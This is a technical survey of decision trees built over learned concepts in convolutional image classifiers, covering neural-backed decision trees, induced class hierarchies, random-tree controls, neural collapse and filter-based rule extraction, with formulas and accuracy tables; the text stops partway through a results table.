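# Decision trees over learned concepts in convolutional image classifiers

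## What a tree over learned concepts is

A decision tree over learned concepts is a tree-shaped explanation of how a neural network classifies images. Each branching point tests for something the network learned in training, such as a visual pattern, a part of an object or a group of similar classes. The series of tests an image passes through serves as the reason for its class. Most of the founding work dates from 2018 to 2021 and concerns convolutional neural networks, which were for years the standard networks for images. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) still includes trees among the main forms of explanation in this field.

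Decision trees are appealing because people can follow a short series of tests but not a network's computations. But the labels on a tree over learned concepts often come from outside the network, so a branching point labeled "wing" may test for wings or for something else that tends to appear in the same photographs.

### From an image to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small windows of weights across this grid. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers under the window and adds up the products. The sum, or activation, is large where the image resembles the pattern in the weights. Each window is called a *filter* (some papers call it a kernel) and detects one learned pattern. A filter's *feature map* is the grid of activations it produces on one image.

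A layer often has hundreds of filters. The next layer applies its own filters to the resulting stack of feature maps, so later filters respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Between layers, the network typically sets negative values to zero and shrinks the maps. Training adjusts all the weights to get the classes right, without specifying what each filter should detect.

The last steps matter most for the trees in this report. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe them for networks whose last convolutional layer has 1,024 filters, each with a feature map of about 14 by 14 positions. A pooling step replaces each map by its average. That leaves 1,024 numbers, the *feature vector*, which record how strongly each pattern is present but no longer where. For every class the final layer holds a *class weight vector*, with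 one weight per feature. The score for class *c* is the weighted sum

$$S_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} F_k$$

where $F_k$ is the average of the *k*-th feature map and $w_{c,k}$ is the weight that class *c* gives it. This score is the *logit*. A last function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total.

Suppose a toy network has two filters, one for black patches and one for red patches, and an image gives the feature vector (2, 0.5). If the class "crow" has weights (1.5, −1) and "cardinal" has (−1, 2), the logits are 2.5 and −1, and the softmax gives "crow" a probability of 0.97. This sum is easy to follow, but one with 1,024 terms is hard to follow. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, point out that a network can reach reliable decisions by adding up very many weak regularities, some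 of them accidents of the training data. In networks with several more layers between the feature maps and the logits, no single weighted sum connects the two.

### The image sets

Papers in this field often use the same few public image sets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, bird, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes. The version of ImageNet that most papers use has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. TinyImageNet is a reduced version with 200 classes and smaller images. Places365 has scenes, such as streets and forest roads, in 365 categories. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) has images of 200 bird species, annotated with attributes such as wing colour, so it is the most common choice for work on parts and named concepts.

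### Decision trees, and why pixels make poor nodes

A decision tree is a set of tests in a branching order. A *node* is a point where a test determines which branch to follow, and a *leaf* is an end point that gives a class. In a survey of ways to combine trees with neural networks, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) distinguish two common kinds of test. An axis-aligned test compares a single input with a threshold, and an oblique test compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold.

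Here is a small invented tree:

```
Is there a bird?
├─ yes: Is the wing black?
│       ├─ yes: crow
│       └─ no:  cardinal
└─ no:  Are there wheels?
        ├─ yes: car
        └─ no:  dog
```

An image that takes the "yes" branch twice is classified as "crow", and the path gives the reason, which is that the image shows a bird with a black wing. The absence of a concept can also be part of the reason, as with "cardinal", where the image shows a bird whose wing is not black.

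In a decision tree over raw pixels, the root might test whether the red value of pixel 412 is above 0.6. A path through such a tree shows exactly how the tree reached its answer but gives no useful reason for it, because if the bird in the image were slightly further left, pixel 412 would show sky.

Training a tree directly on pixels also lowers accuracy. In *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data*, Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues (2024) did this with CART, a standard algorithm that uses axis-aligned tests. The tree reached 86.00% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 30.46% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gets 10%. Their own best tree, which has a small convolutional filter in every node, got 68.64% on CIFAR-10, and the best network they cite gets 99.5%.

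Digits are the easiest case for a tree over pixels. Frosst and Hinton gave each node a weight for every pixel of an MNIST image and got 94.45% accuracy from a tree of depth 8. Training the tree partly on a convolutional network's predictions raised this to 96.76%, against 99.21% for the network itself. They could also display a node's weights as a picture. One node that separated 3 from 8 had learned to respond to the two strokes that would close a 3 into an 8. This works because MNIST digits are all centred and about the same size, so a given pixel means roughly the same thing in every image, which isn't true of photographs.

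A tree over learned concepts tests what the network has computed from an image instead of testing the pixels directly. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2021) trains a tree that takes the activations of an internal layer as input and imitates only the layers after it. Such a tree explains how features lead to classes but not how pixels lead to features, so it cannot be used to check a reader's interpretation of a feature.

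### Hard and soft routing

With *hard routing*, an image follows one branch at each node and reaches one leaf. With *soft routing*, every branch gets a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching the leaf at its end. In Frosst and Hinton's tree, the probability of going right at a node is $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the input, $w$ and $b$ are the node's learned weights and offset, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

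Hard and soft routing can give different predictions when an early node assigns similar probabilities to its branches. Suppose a crow is half hidden behind a car, and the root of the invented tree gives "bird" 0.45 and "no bird" 0.55. Hard routing follows "no bird" and can no longer reach "crow". Soft routing follows both branches. If the wing node gives "black" 0.95 and the wheel node gives each of its branches 0.5, "crow" gets 0.45 × 0.95, or about 0.43, while "car" and "dog" get 0.275 each, so the tree predicts "crow".

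Recent work suggests that early errors are a serious problem. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on four image sets by having them answer a tree's questions one after another. In all 12 combinations of model and image set, this was less accurate than asking for the class directly, partly because a wrong answer near the root permanently ruled out the correct class. These models are not convolutional classifiers, but any tree with hard routing has the same weakness.

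Soft routing complicates the explanation. In the example, the path to "crow" takes the "yes, bird" branch, which had the lower probability at the root, so "because there is a bird" is too strong. If the tree averages the answers of all its leaves, every node contributes to every prediction. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging raised accuracy slightly, but they used only the most probable leaf's answer to keep the explanation to one path.

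### What to put in the nodes

Anyone building such a tree has to decide first what the nodes will hold, because much of the rest follows from that.

Groups of classes are the concepts that require the fewest additions to a network. To build neural-backed decision trees, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, average the class weight vectors of similar classes and send an image towards the group whose average best matches the image's feature vector. A tree can also use the filters that every convolutional network already has. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, treat each filter of a trained network as an on/off switch and extract rules from trees that test these switches. But Zhang and Zhu (2018) warn in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* that a filter in a late layer usually responds to a mixture of patterns, and may respond to both the head and the tail of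 an animal. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, therefore add a penalty during training that pushes each filter towards a single object part before they build their tree.

The remaining options use something a person can recognise from the start. In ProtoTree, from *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020), each node holds a learned vector that is shown to people as a patch from a training photograph. A builder can also fix a list of named concepts in advance. In *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019) train a small classifier for each concept on a network's activations, without changing the network's inner layers. The alternative is a concept bottleneck, a model that first scores the named concepts and then predicts the class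 from those scores. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a tree for the second step. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives every inner node a set of named concepts with learned weights.

| What the nodes hold | What a node computes | Where its name comes from | Does the network need retraining? | Does the tree replace part of the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
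| Groups of classes | The match between the feature vector and the average class weight vector of each child group | WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns, consulted after training | Not to build the tree, but the best results rely on it | Yes, the final layer |
| Filters of an ordinary network | Whether a filter's activation exceeds its average over the training images | A person who inspects the images that activate the filter most | No | No, it approximates the later layers |
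| Filters trained to match parts | A pattern of filter contributions shared by the predictions on a group of images | A person who assigns part names to the filters after training | Yes | No, it only describes predictions |
| Image patches | The distance between a learned vector and the nearest patch of the feature maps | No words: a patch from a training image stands in for a name | Yes | Yes, the tree gives the class |
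| Named concepts, ordinary network | The yes or no of a small classifier that reads the network's activations | The labels on the images that trained the small classifier | No | No, it only describes predictions |
| Named concepts, concept bottleneck | Whether a concept's score passes a threshold | A list fixed before training | Yes | Yes, the step from concepts to class |

A name that someone attaches after training is a *post-hoc label* and plays no part in the computation. A name fixed before training is more likely to describe what the node learned, because it shaped that learning, but a score trained to track "black wing" can still track something that merely accompanies black wings.

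### Fidelity, meaning and usefulness

Papers on these trees tend not to separate three questions that need different evidence: whether the tree agrees with the network, whether a node responds to the concept it is named after, and whether a person can use the tree for anything.

*Fidelity*, the standard measure of agreement, is the share of inputs on which the tree gives the same answer as the model it is meant to explain. Li and colleagues trace this use of the word to TREPAN, an algorithm from the 1990s that grew trees by querying a trained network. Chyung and colleagues compared a shallow tree's predictions with their network's on four classes of photographs, and the two agreed on about 91% of images. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares answers with the true classes. A tree and a network that are each right on 80% of images may disagree on up to 40% if their errors fall on different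 images. Where the tree itself does the classifying, as in ProtoTree, there is no second model, so fidelity is perfect by construction.

None of this bears on meaning. Two lines are enough to show it:

- A network answers "crow" when filter 7 is above 0.5 and "cardinal" otherwise, and a tree with that one test gives the same answer on every image, so its fidelity is 100%.
- The label on the tree's only node is "black wing", but filter 7 responds to bare branches, where the crows in the training photographs happened to sit.

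Townsend and colleagues accept that their own method's rules approximate the network whatever labels people give the filters. High accuracy doesn't show that the labels are right either. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that photographs of one bird species share many visual cues beyond the annotated attributes, so a model can recognise the species from those cues while its concept scores fail to track the attributes they name. Testing what a node means requires comparing its response with the presence of the named thing, preferably on images where the thing appears without its usual surroundings, or the surroundings without the thing. Even a node that passes this test may detect something the network does not rely on, because a small classifier can find "wheel" in a network's activations whether or not "wheel" affects the network's answer.

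Usefulness depends on the reader and the task. Wan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can check its predictions and notice when it has made a sizable mistake. Researchers can test this only with people. Many papers report size instead, since no one can follow a tree with thousands of nodes. ProtoTree does well by that measure, with about 200 patches for the 200 species in CUB and an average of eight decisions per image. But a short tree labeled with familiar words is just as easy to follow when the labels are wrong, and a reader who finds the crow tree convincing will trust it on a photograph of a cardinal on a bare branch.

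## Turning a network's final layer into a tree of classes

A neural-backed decision tree keeps every layer of a trained network except the last, which it replaces with a tree of classes. The leaves are individual classes, and the inner nodes are groups of classes, such as animals or vehicles. Wan and colleagues posted the method in 2020 and published a revised version with higher accuracy in 2021. All the tree's weights come from the class weight vectors in the original final layer, so the tree takes little compute to build, and we can say exactly what an inner node computes, which is less than a name like "animal" suggests.

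### From weight vectors to a hierarchy

Suppose a trained network has $K$ classes with weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_K$. The builder first divides each vector by its length,

$$\hat{w}_k = \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k \rVert}$$

so that only its direction counts. Agglomerative clustering then starts with every class in a group of its own and keeps merging the two most similar groups until one group is left. The record of these $K-1$ merges is a binary tree, the *induced hierarchy*.

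How similar two groups are depends on the linkage rule. *HCL-FF* (2026), which reuses the recipe to get class hierarchies for a different training method, uses Ward linkage. This rule merges the groups $A$ and $B$ with the lowest value of

$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert m_A - m_B \rVert^2$$

where $|A|$ is the number of classes in $A$ and $m_A$ is their average vector. For two single classes, this works out to one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The first two classes to merge are therefore the ones whose vectors point in the most similar directions.

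The clustering uses no images or class names. It groups cat and dog together if the network weighs its features in similar proportions for both, which could be because of their fur, their four legs, or the carpets they lie on.

### From an image to a leaf

Each inner node gets the mean of the original weight vectors of the classes below it. If $L(i)$ is the set of leaves under node $i$, its vector is

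$$r_i = \frac{1}{|L(i)|}\sum_{k \in L(i)} w_k$$

and a leaf simply keeps its own $w_k$. An image with feature vector $x$ starts at the root. At each node, the tree multiplies $x$ with the vector of every child and turns the results into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(r_j \cdot x)}{\sum_{l \in C(i)} \exp(r_l \cdot x)}$$

Here $C(i)$ is the set of children of node $i$. With soft routing, class $k$ gets the probability

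$$p(k) = \prod_{(i \to j)\ \text{on the path to}\ k} p(j \mid i)$$

and the class with the highest probability is the tree's answer.

In a tree with only a root and $K$ leaves, every child's vector is a class weight vector, so the tree is identical to the original final layer. Any difference between a neural-backed tree and its network therefore comes from the inner nodes.

### An inner node averages logits

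Multiplying $x$ with an average of vectors gives the same result as averaging the separate products. Each of those products is the logit $S_k$ of one class, so

$$r_i \cdot x = \frac{1}{|L(i)|}\sum_{k \in L(i)} w_k \cdot x = \frac{1}{|L(i)|}\sum_{k \in L(i)} S_k$$

An inner node's score is the mean of its classes' logits, including any offsets the final layer adds. Wan and colleagues use this identity to run the whole tree on the network's ordinary output. An "animal" node therefore provides no information about the image beyond what is already in the class scores.

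A small example shows how much the averaging matters. A network has four classes, and the tree groups cat with dog under "animal" and plane with ship under "vehicle". For one image the results are:

| | Cat | Dog | Plane | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| Probability, flat network | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Probability, tree with soft routing | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

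The flat network predicts "plane", the class with the highest logit. In the tree, "animal" scores (2.0 + 1.6)/2 = 1.8 and "vehicle" scores (2.2 − 1.0)/2 = 0.6, so the softmax at the root gives 0.77 to "animal" and 0.23 to "vehicle". Below "animal", cat gets 0.60 and dog 0.40, and below "vehicle", plane gets 0.96 and ship 0.04. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives "cat" the highest probability, and hard routing also selects "cat".

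The plane loses because the image looks nothing like a ship. If the ship's logit were 1.0 instead of −1.0 and nothing else changed, "vehicle" would score 1.6, plane would get 0.35 and cat 0.33, and the tree would answer "plane", as the flat network does in both cases. A vehicle detector should respond to a plane whether or not the plane resembles a ship, but a group's mean logit responds fully only when the image fits most of the group's classes.

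### Training the network to suit the tree

An ordinary network learns to separate classes, and nothing in its training separates the averages of groups of classes. Wan and colleagues therefore train it further, or again from scratch, with an added term that they call the *tree supervision loss*. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. The usual one for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The combined loss at training step $t$ is

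$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_t\,\mathrm{CE}(p_{\text{flat}}, y) + \omega_t\,\mathrm{CE}(p_{\text{tree}}, y)$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $p_{\text{flat}}$ holds the network's ordinary class probabilities and $p_{\text{tree}}$ holds those from soft routing. The hierarchy stays fixed throughout.

The weight $\omega_t$ starts at 0 and grows linearly, to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 5 for TinyImageNet and ImageNet, while $\beta_t$ falls linearly. The tree loss is phased in because the class weight vectors and their averages mean very little early in training, when a strong tree loss would slow learning down. The paper's appendix instead gives the weights as 1 and 10, which are probably left over from the 2020 version, where the same numbers appear. Anyone reproducing the results may need to try both settings.

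Suppose the image in the example above is a plane. Ordinary cross-entropy would lower the ship logit slightly, because ship is a wrong answer. The tree loss raises it, because a higher ship logit raises the score of "vehicle", and this outweighs the small increase in loss at the node that separates plane from ship. Training of this kind makes the logits of grouped classes rise and fall together. In that sense the network learns to compute something closer to a group score, but it does so because the builder imposed the group.

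Without the extra loss, accuracy falls steeply once there are many classes. Wan and colleagues ran ResNet18, a common mid-sized convolutional network, as a tree with soft routing:

| Image set | Classes | Original network | Tree without the special loss | Tree with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64.13% | 45.51% | 63.77% |

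On CIFAR-100, the tree without the special loss is 14 percentage points less accurate than the network it came from, so the two must disagree on at least 14% of images. This tree therefore poorly describes how the original network classifies images. The tree with the loss is accurate, but it describes the retrained network. Someone who has to explain a network already in use without changing it can use only the less accurate tree.

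The weight given to the tree's loss involves a trade-off between the tree's accuracy and the flat network's. In the 2020 version, Wan and colleagues varied the weight of a related loss for trees with hard routing on CIFAR-100. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 10 increased the tree's accuracy from 66.84% to 73.23% and lowered the flat network's from 76.20% to 75.63%. At a weight of 100, both were worse.

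That related loss is a form of hierarchical softmax, which averages the cross-entropies at the nodes on the correct path. With soft routing on CIFAR-100, it reached 74.09% accuracy, against 77.09% for the tree supervision loss, though the paper's column of differences lists the gap as 1.83 points. The formulas don't explain the lower accuracy, because the two losses as printed differ only by a constant factor. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the tree supervision loss sums the same node terms that hierarchical softmax averages. A binary tree over 100 classes has 99 inner nodes, but Wan and colleagues gave the averaged loss only ten times the weight, which leaves it with about a tenth of the strength of the tree supervision loss. The gap may come from this difference in strength or from a detail of the code.

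### How accurate the trees are

With the special loss, the trees perform nearly as well as their networks, and sometimes better. In the table, WideResNet is a larger network than ResNet18, and EfficientNet-ES is a compact network designed for fast hardware.

| Image set | Network | Original network | Tree, soft routing | Tree, hard routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 97.62% | 97.55% | 97.55% |
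| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 94.97% | 94.82% | 94.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.97% | 82.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 74.29% |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | 67.65% | 67.72% | 64.39% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 64.13% | 64.23% or 63.77% | 61.60% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-ES | 77.23% | 76.60% | 74.79% (2020 version) |

The paper gives two accuracy figures for ResNet18 on TinyImageNet, one just above the original network's and one just below it. Whether the tree "matches" the network there depends on which figure is used, though differences this small don't mean much. Wan and colleagues warn in *Neural-Backed Decision Trees*, the page that documents their code, that accuracy may vary by 0.1 to 0.2 points because they retrained the models.

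Soft routing is at least as accurate as hard routing in every row. The gap is at most about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and larger on datasets with more classes, up to 3.3 points for WideResNet on TinyImageNet. Most of the paper's best results therefore depend on soft routing, whose predictions a single path through the tree cannot fully explain. Training with the soft version of the loss gave the best results even for trees that used hard routing, which is odd, according to the code page.

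Much of the neural-backed trees' lead over earlier trees on ImageNet reflects eight years of progress in networks. The best earlier tree-based method in the comparison, Network of Experts, reached 61.29%, about 15 points less, but it used a tree on top of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Deep neural decision forests, which combine many trees, are a fairer comparison because they were tested on the same ResNet18. They got 67.18% on CIFAR-100 and 44.56% on TinyImageNet, still well below the neural-backed trees.

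### Other sources for the hierarchy

The routing and the loss work with any tree that has the classes as leaves, including one that isn't built from the weights. The choice of tree determines which groups a reader sees.

WordNet is the obvious alternative because its groups come with names. In the 2020 version, Wan and colleagues compared it with the induced hierarchy on ResNet10, a small network, using hard routing. The two were nearly equal on CIFAR-10 (93.65% for WordNet, 93.32% for induced) and CIFAR-100 (71.79% and 71.70%), but WordNet was worse on TinyImageNet (52.33% and 56.50%). They attribute this to WordNet grouping birds with cats, as animals, when photographs of birds look more like photographs of planes, with sky behind them. This is plausible, but if the induced hierarchy groups birds with planes because of the sky, the node above them is about backgrounds, and the label WordNet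 supplies for the pair won't describe that.

The published version adds a tree built using information gain, the measure that classical algorithms use to choose the test that best separates the classes. This tree takes the network's features as input and was also less accurate than the induced tree.

Kang and Lin (2021), in *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, build the hierarchy from the network's mistakes. They count how often the network mistakes each class for each other class on test images and divide by the number of images in the class. The similarity of two classes is the average of the two directions, such as cat mistaken for dog and dog mistaken for cat. The most similar classes merge first, and the similarity of larger groups is the average over their members. A threshold allows three or more classes to merge at once, which binary clustering cannot do, and an optional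 setting lets a class sit in two groups. The method doesn't need access to the weights, but it needs labelled images and enough mistakes to count. A class that the network never confuses with any other ends up directly under the root.

Kang and Lin then replaced the induced hierarchies with their own trees and trained with Wan and colleagues' loss. Accuracy was 0.16 to 0.25 points higher in three of four comparisons, which is about as much as it varies with retraining. In the fourth, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, it was 0.93 points lower. So trees built from confusion do about as well as trees built from weights.

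A third approach, *From Logits to Hierarchies* (Palumbo, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2024), uses only the logits. It starts with each class as its own group and selects the group with the lowest total confidence. It then takes the images that the network assigns to that group, removes the group's classes from the softmax, and finds which other group receives the most probability on average. Those two groups merge, and the procedure repeats. For example, if "cat" receives the most probability on dog images once "dog" is removed, dog and cat merge. For ImageNet, the whole computation took under half a minute on a processor.

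The tree for a strong ImageNet classifier separated most artifacts from most organisms and put 58 of the 60 bird classes in one branch. But it placed dogsleds, snowmobiles and bobsleds next to huskies and malamutes, deep among the animals. Palumbo and colleagues read this as a possible bias in the classifier, and snow is the obvious candidate for what these classes share. They don't turn their tree into a classifier, so its accuracy under the tree supervision loss is unknown. Still, the misplaced vehicles are more useful than the correctly grouped animals for finding out what a network has learned.

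### What random trees show

A tree that groups classes by meaning may perform well for reasons unrelated to the meaning. Splitting a large problem into smaller ones can help by itself, and a network trained on a given tree can adapt to that tree. The natural control is a tree of the same shape with the classes randomly shuffled among its leaves.

Helm, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing a Hierarchy for Multi-Class Classification Problems*, ran this control on a related kind of tree. They extracted features of CIFAR-100 images from a pretrained network that they left unchanged. On a tenth of the data, they trained forests of decision trees in two stages, one forest to choose a group of classes and another to choose the class within the group. The results were:

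| Grouping of the 100 classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (one flat forest) | 27.1% |
| Random groups, same sizes as the induced ones | 39.7% and 40.3% |
| Induced groups, two clustering methods | 51.0% and 53.8% |
| The official CIFAR-100 superclasses | 52.9% |

About half of the improvement came from grouping the classes at all, and the other half depended on which classes were grouped together. The two-stage classifiers also had more trees in total than the flat one, though Helm and colleagues say that more trees would generally not help the flat forest much. On a set of chest X-rays with only 11 classes, neither random nor real groups made any difference.

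Other random controls point in different directions, depending on what training does with the hierarchy:

- In *SEAL* (2025), a method for sorting unlabelled images into known and new classes, random coarse labels were disastrous. Accuracy on CUB fell from 66.2% to 30.3%.
- *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) trains classifiers so that their errors stay close to the right answer in a hierarchy. With a random hierarchy, errors landed further away, but for some settings the network made fewer of them than with the real one.
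- *Leveraging Hierarchical Structures for Few-Shot Musical Instrument Recognition* (2021) tries ten random trees on audio. The best classified about as well as the real family tree of instruments, and the worst did worse than no tree.

The musical case is a warning against testing a single random tree, because the result depends on which one the builder happens to draw.

No one appears to have published a random-tree control for neural-backed decision trees. Wan and colleagues' code has an option to generate a random hierarchy, but its documentation reports no accuracy for one. The closest substitute is the comparison with WordNet, which suggests that the choice of tree matters on TinyImageNet and hardly at all on CIFAR-10. Until someone runs the control, high accuracy is weak evidence that the groups in an induced hierarchy reflect anything the network has learned. A builder could run it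 with little effort by shuffling the leaves of the induced tree and retraining with the same loss, perhaps ten times.

There is better evidence that the errors of trained networks follow some meaningful groups of classes. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) compares the official superclasses of CIFAR-100 with 1,000 shuffled versions. The real grouping fitted the errors of a trained ResNet-34 significantly better than the shuffled ones, but had no advantage for an untrained network. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) sorted the ImageNet classes into animals, artifacts and others, and also into three random groups of the same sizes. A ResNet-50 put 97.7% of images in the right real group but only 87.6% in the right random group, so its mistakes mostly stay among classes of the same kind. These results make it likely that a network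 contains a sensible hierarchy, but people drew up the groups in advance, so the results don't show whether clustering the weights finds it.

### Do better networks give more sensible trees?

In *Making decision trees accurate again*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) claim that when a neural-backed decision tree (NBDT) is built from a network, "the higher accuracy, the more interpretable the NBDT". If they are right, a readable tree does not require giving up accuracy.

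Their evidence is two trees for CIFAR-10. The tree from WideResNet, which has 97.62% accuracy, splits animals from vehicles at the root. The tree from ResNet10, which has 93.64% accuracy, puts airplane, cat and frog in the same branch, though the three have no obvious connection. But this is only one pair of networks on one set of ten classes. The networks also differ in size, and the authors judged by eye which tree made more sense.

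When Kang and Lin built a tree from the class confusions of a ResNet10 with the same 93.64% accuracy, they got exactly the tree that Wan and colleagues had obtained from the weights of WideResNet. So the less accurate network did contain the sensible hierarchy, but clustering the weights had missed it. At least in this case, the strange tree seems to reflect the extraction method more than what the network had learned.

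### Neural collapse

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the claim to fail for networks trained for a very long time. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, reported *neural collapse*, in which a classifier's last layer approaches a simple geometric pattern after the classifier has stopped making errors on the training images. The feature vectors of all images in a class cluster around their average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, move towards equal lengths and equal angles between every pair, with the angles as large as possible. The class weight vectors line up with these averages.

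The angle follows from a short calculation. Let $K$ vectors of length 1 sum to zero, with the same cosine $c$ between any two. The squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)c$. Since this must be zero,

$$c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

which is about −0.11 for ten classes and −0.01 for a hundred. In this state cat is exactly as far from dog as it is from truck. Every pair of classes has the same Ward cost, and clustering has nothing to work with. The algorithm would still produce a tree, because it always does, but the tree would depend on tiny leftover differences or on the order of the classes in a file. A program that then looked up names in WordNet would label its nodes all the same.

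Complete collapse would also make accuracy on the training images useless for choosing between trees. Scale the logits so that an image's true class gets 1, which means every other class gets $-1/(K-1)$. A branch that contains the true class and has $m$ classes in total then has the mean logit

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(1 - \frac{m-1}{K-1}\right) = \frac{K-m}{m(K-1)}$$

The branch containing the true class has a positive mean, while any branch without it has a negative mean of $-1/(K-1)$. The correct branch therefore has the higher score at every node of every possible tree, so a random tree would classify the training images perfectly.

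The correct branch's lead, however, is only $1/m$ of the true class's lead over each rival in the flat network, where $m$ is the number of classes in each branch. At the root of a balanced tree over 100 classes, $m$ is 50, so the lead is one fiftieth as large. If the logits' errors on new images are independent, averaging 50 logits reduces the scatter only by a factor of about seven. This may partly explain why trees without the special loss do so badly on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The calculation assumes an idealised network, though, and no one seems to have tested it on these trees.

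Malashin and colleagues measured how relations between classes change during training on ImageNet. At successive points in training, they estimated how much the features of different classes overlap and correlated the resulting distances with distances in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly in the first five epochs (passes through the training images), peaked at about 0.6 in the top layers midway through training, and then declined. They conclude that the final phase of training removes the relations between classes from the features.

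Wan and colleagues' claim would suggest the opposite, since accuracy usually keeps rising while the match with WordNet gets worse. But Malashin and colleagues measured features, and the induced hierarchy is built from weight vectors. Under neural collapse the two align, so we can infer that the hierarchy should also match WordNet less closely late in training. A direct test would build an induced hierarchy at several points during one training run and compare each with WordNet, but no such test seems to exist.

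Real networks also stop short of full collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that standard training does not enforce it. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for it, including equally many images per class and labels without errors. Full collapse also requires enough features. $K$ equally spread vectors need $K-1$ dimensions, so a ResNet18 with 512 features cannot hold 1,000 of them. In *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022), the average cosine between classes approached a slightly negative number in ordinary training, but individual pairs varied around it. The clustering uses that variation. Enough of it can remain in a very accurate network, as WideResNet's tidy tree for CIFAR-10 shows, and Palumbo and colleagues still recovered much of WordNet from the logits of a strong classifier.

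It seems that a network must be good enough to have learned how classes relate, but that further training can then gradually weaken those relations in the final layer. A builder can check for this before clustering by measuring the spread of the cosines between class weight vectors, which *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) tracks for a different purpose. If nearly all the cosines are close to $-1/(K-1)$, little is left to cluster, and it is probably better to take the hierarchy from an earlier point in training or from the network's confusions on images it did not train on.

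## Fitting a tree to the filters of a trained network

Unlike an induced hierarchy, which uses only class scores, a tree can use the filters that help produce those scores. The network stays unchanged, and each node tests whether one filter in a late convolutional layer responds to the image. Several later methods of this kind are modeled on ERIC, which Townsend and colleagues published in 2020.

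### Turning each filter into a switch

ERIC first runs all the training images through the network. Filter $k$ produces a feature map $A_{i,k}$ on image $i$, and ERIC reduces this map to its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The filter's threshold is its mean norm over the $n$ training images,

$$\theta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert A_{i,k}\rVert_1$$

and the filter counts as "on" for any image whose norm exceeds $\theta_k$. Suppose a filter has norms of 2, 4, 6 and 12 on four training images. The mean is 6, so only the last image counts as "on". The third image sits exactly at the threshold and gets the same code as the first.

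### Growing the tree

Each image is now a row of on/off values, and its target is the class that the network gave it, whether or not that class is correct. ERIC grows the tree with a variant of C4.5, a standard algorithm that tries every filter at a node and keeps the one that best separates the classes. Townsend and colleagues measure separation with the Gini impurity,

$$G = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

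where $p_c$ is the share of the node's images in class $c$. It is zero when all the images belong to one class.

A set of three bedroom images and three kitchen images has an impurity of 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If a filter is on for all three bedrooms and one kitchen, the "on" branch has an impurity of 1 − (9/16 + 1/16) = 0.375, and the "off" branch, which contains the other two kitchens, has an impurity of 0. The average impurity after the split, weighted by the number of images in each branch, is 4/6 × 0.375 = 0.25, half the original impurity.

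A maximum depth $d$ and a stopping ratio $\alpha$ limit the tree's growth. The maximum depth allows up to $d+1$ conditions on a path, and the stopping ratio is the smallest share of a node's images that a branch may receive. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a node with 1,000 images cannot have a branch with fewer than 10. Each leaf gives the most common class among its images.

Every path from the root to a leaf is a rule, such as "if filter 7 is on and filter 12 is off, the image is a bedroom". When a split lowers the impurity but leaves the same class in the majority on both sides, ERIC merges the two rules by dropping their last condition.

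### Results on road scenes

Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on five scene classes from Places365: desert roads, driveways, forest roads, highways and streets. They trained VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, from scratch on each of the ten possible sets of three classes. The best settings were the last convolutional layer and a depth of 5. In the table, "program" means the extracted rules, and "conditions" is the total number of tests in them.

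| Classes | Network, test accuracy | Program, test accuracy | Loss in points | Filters used | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
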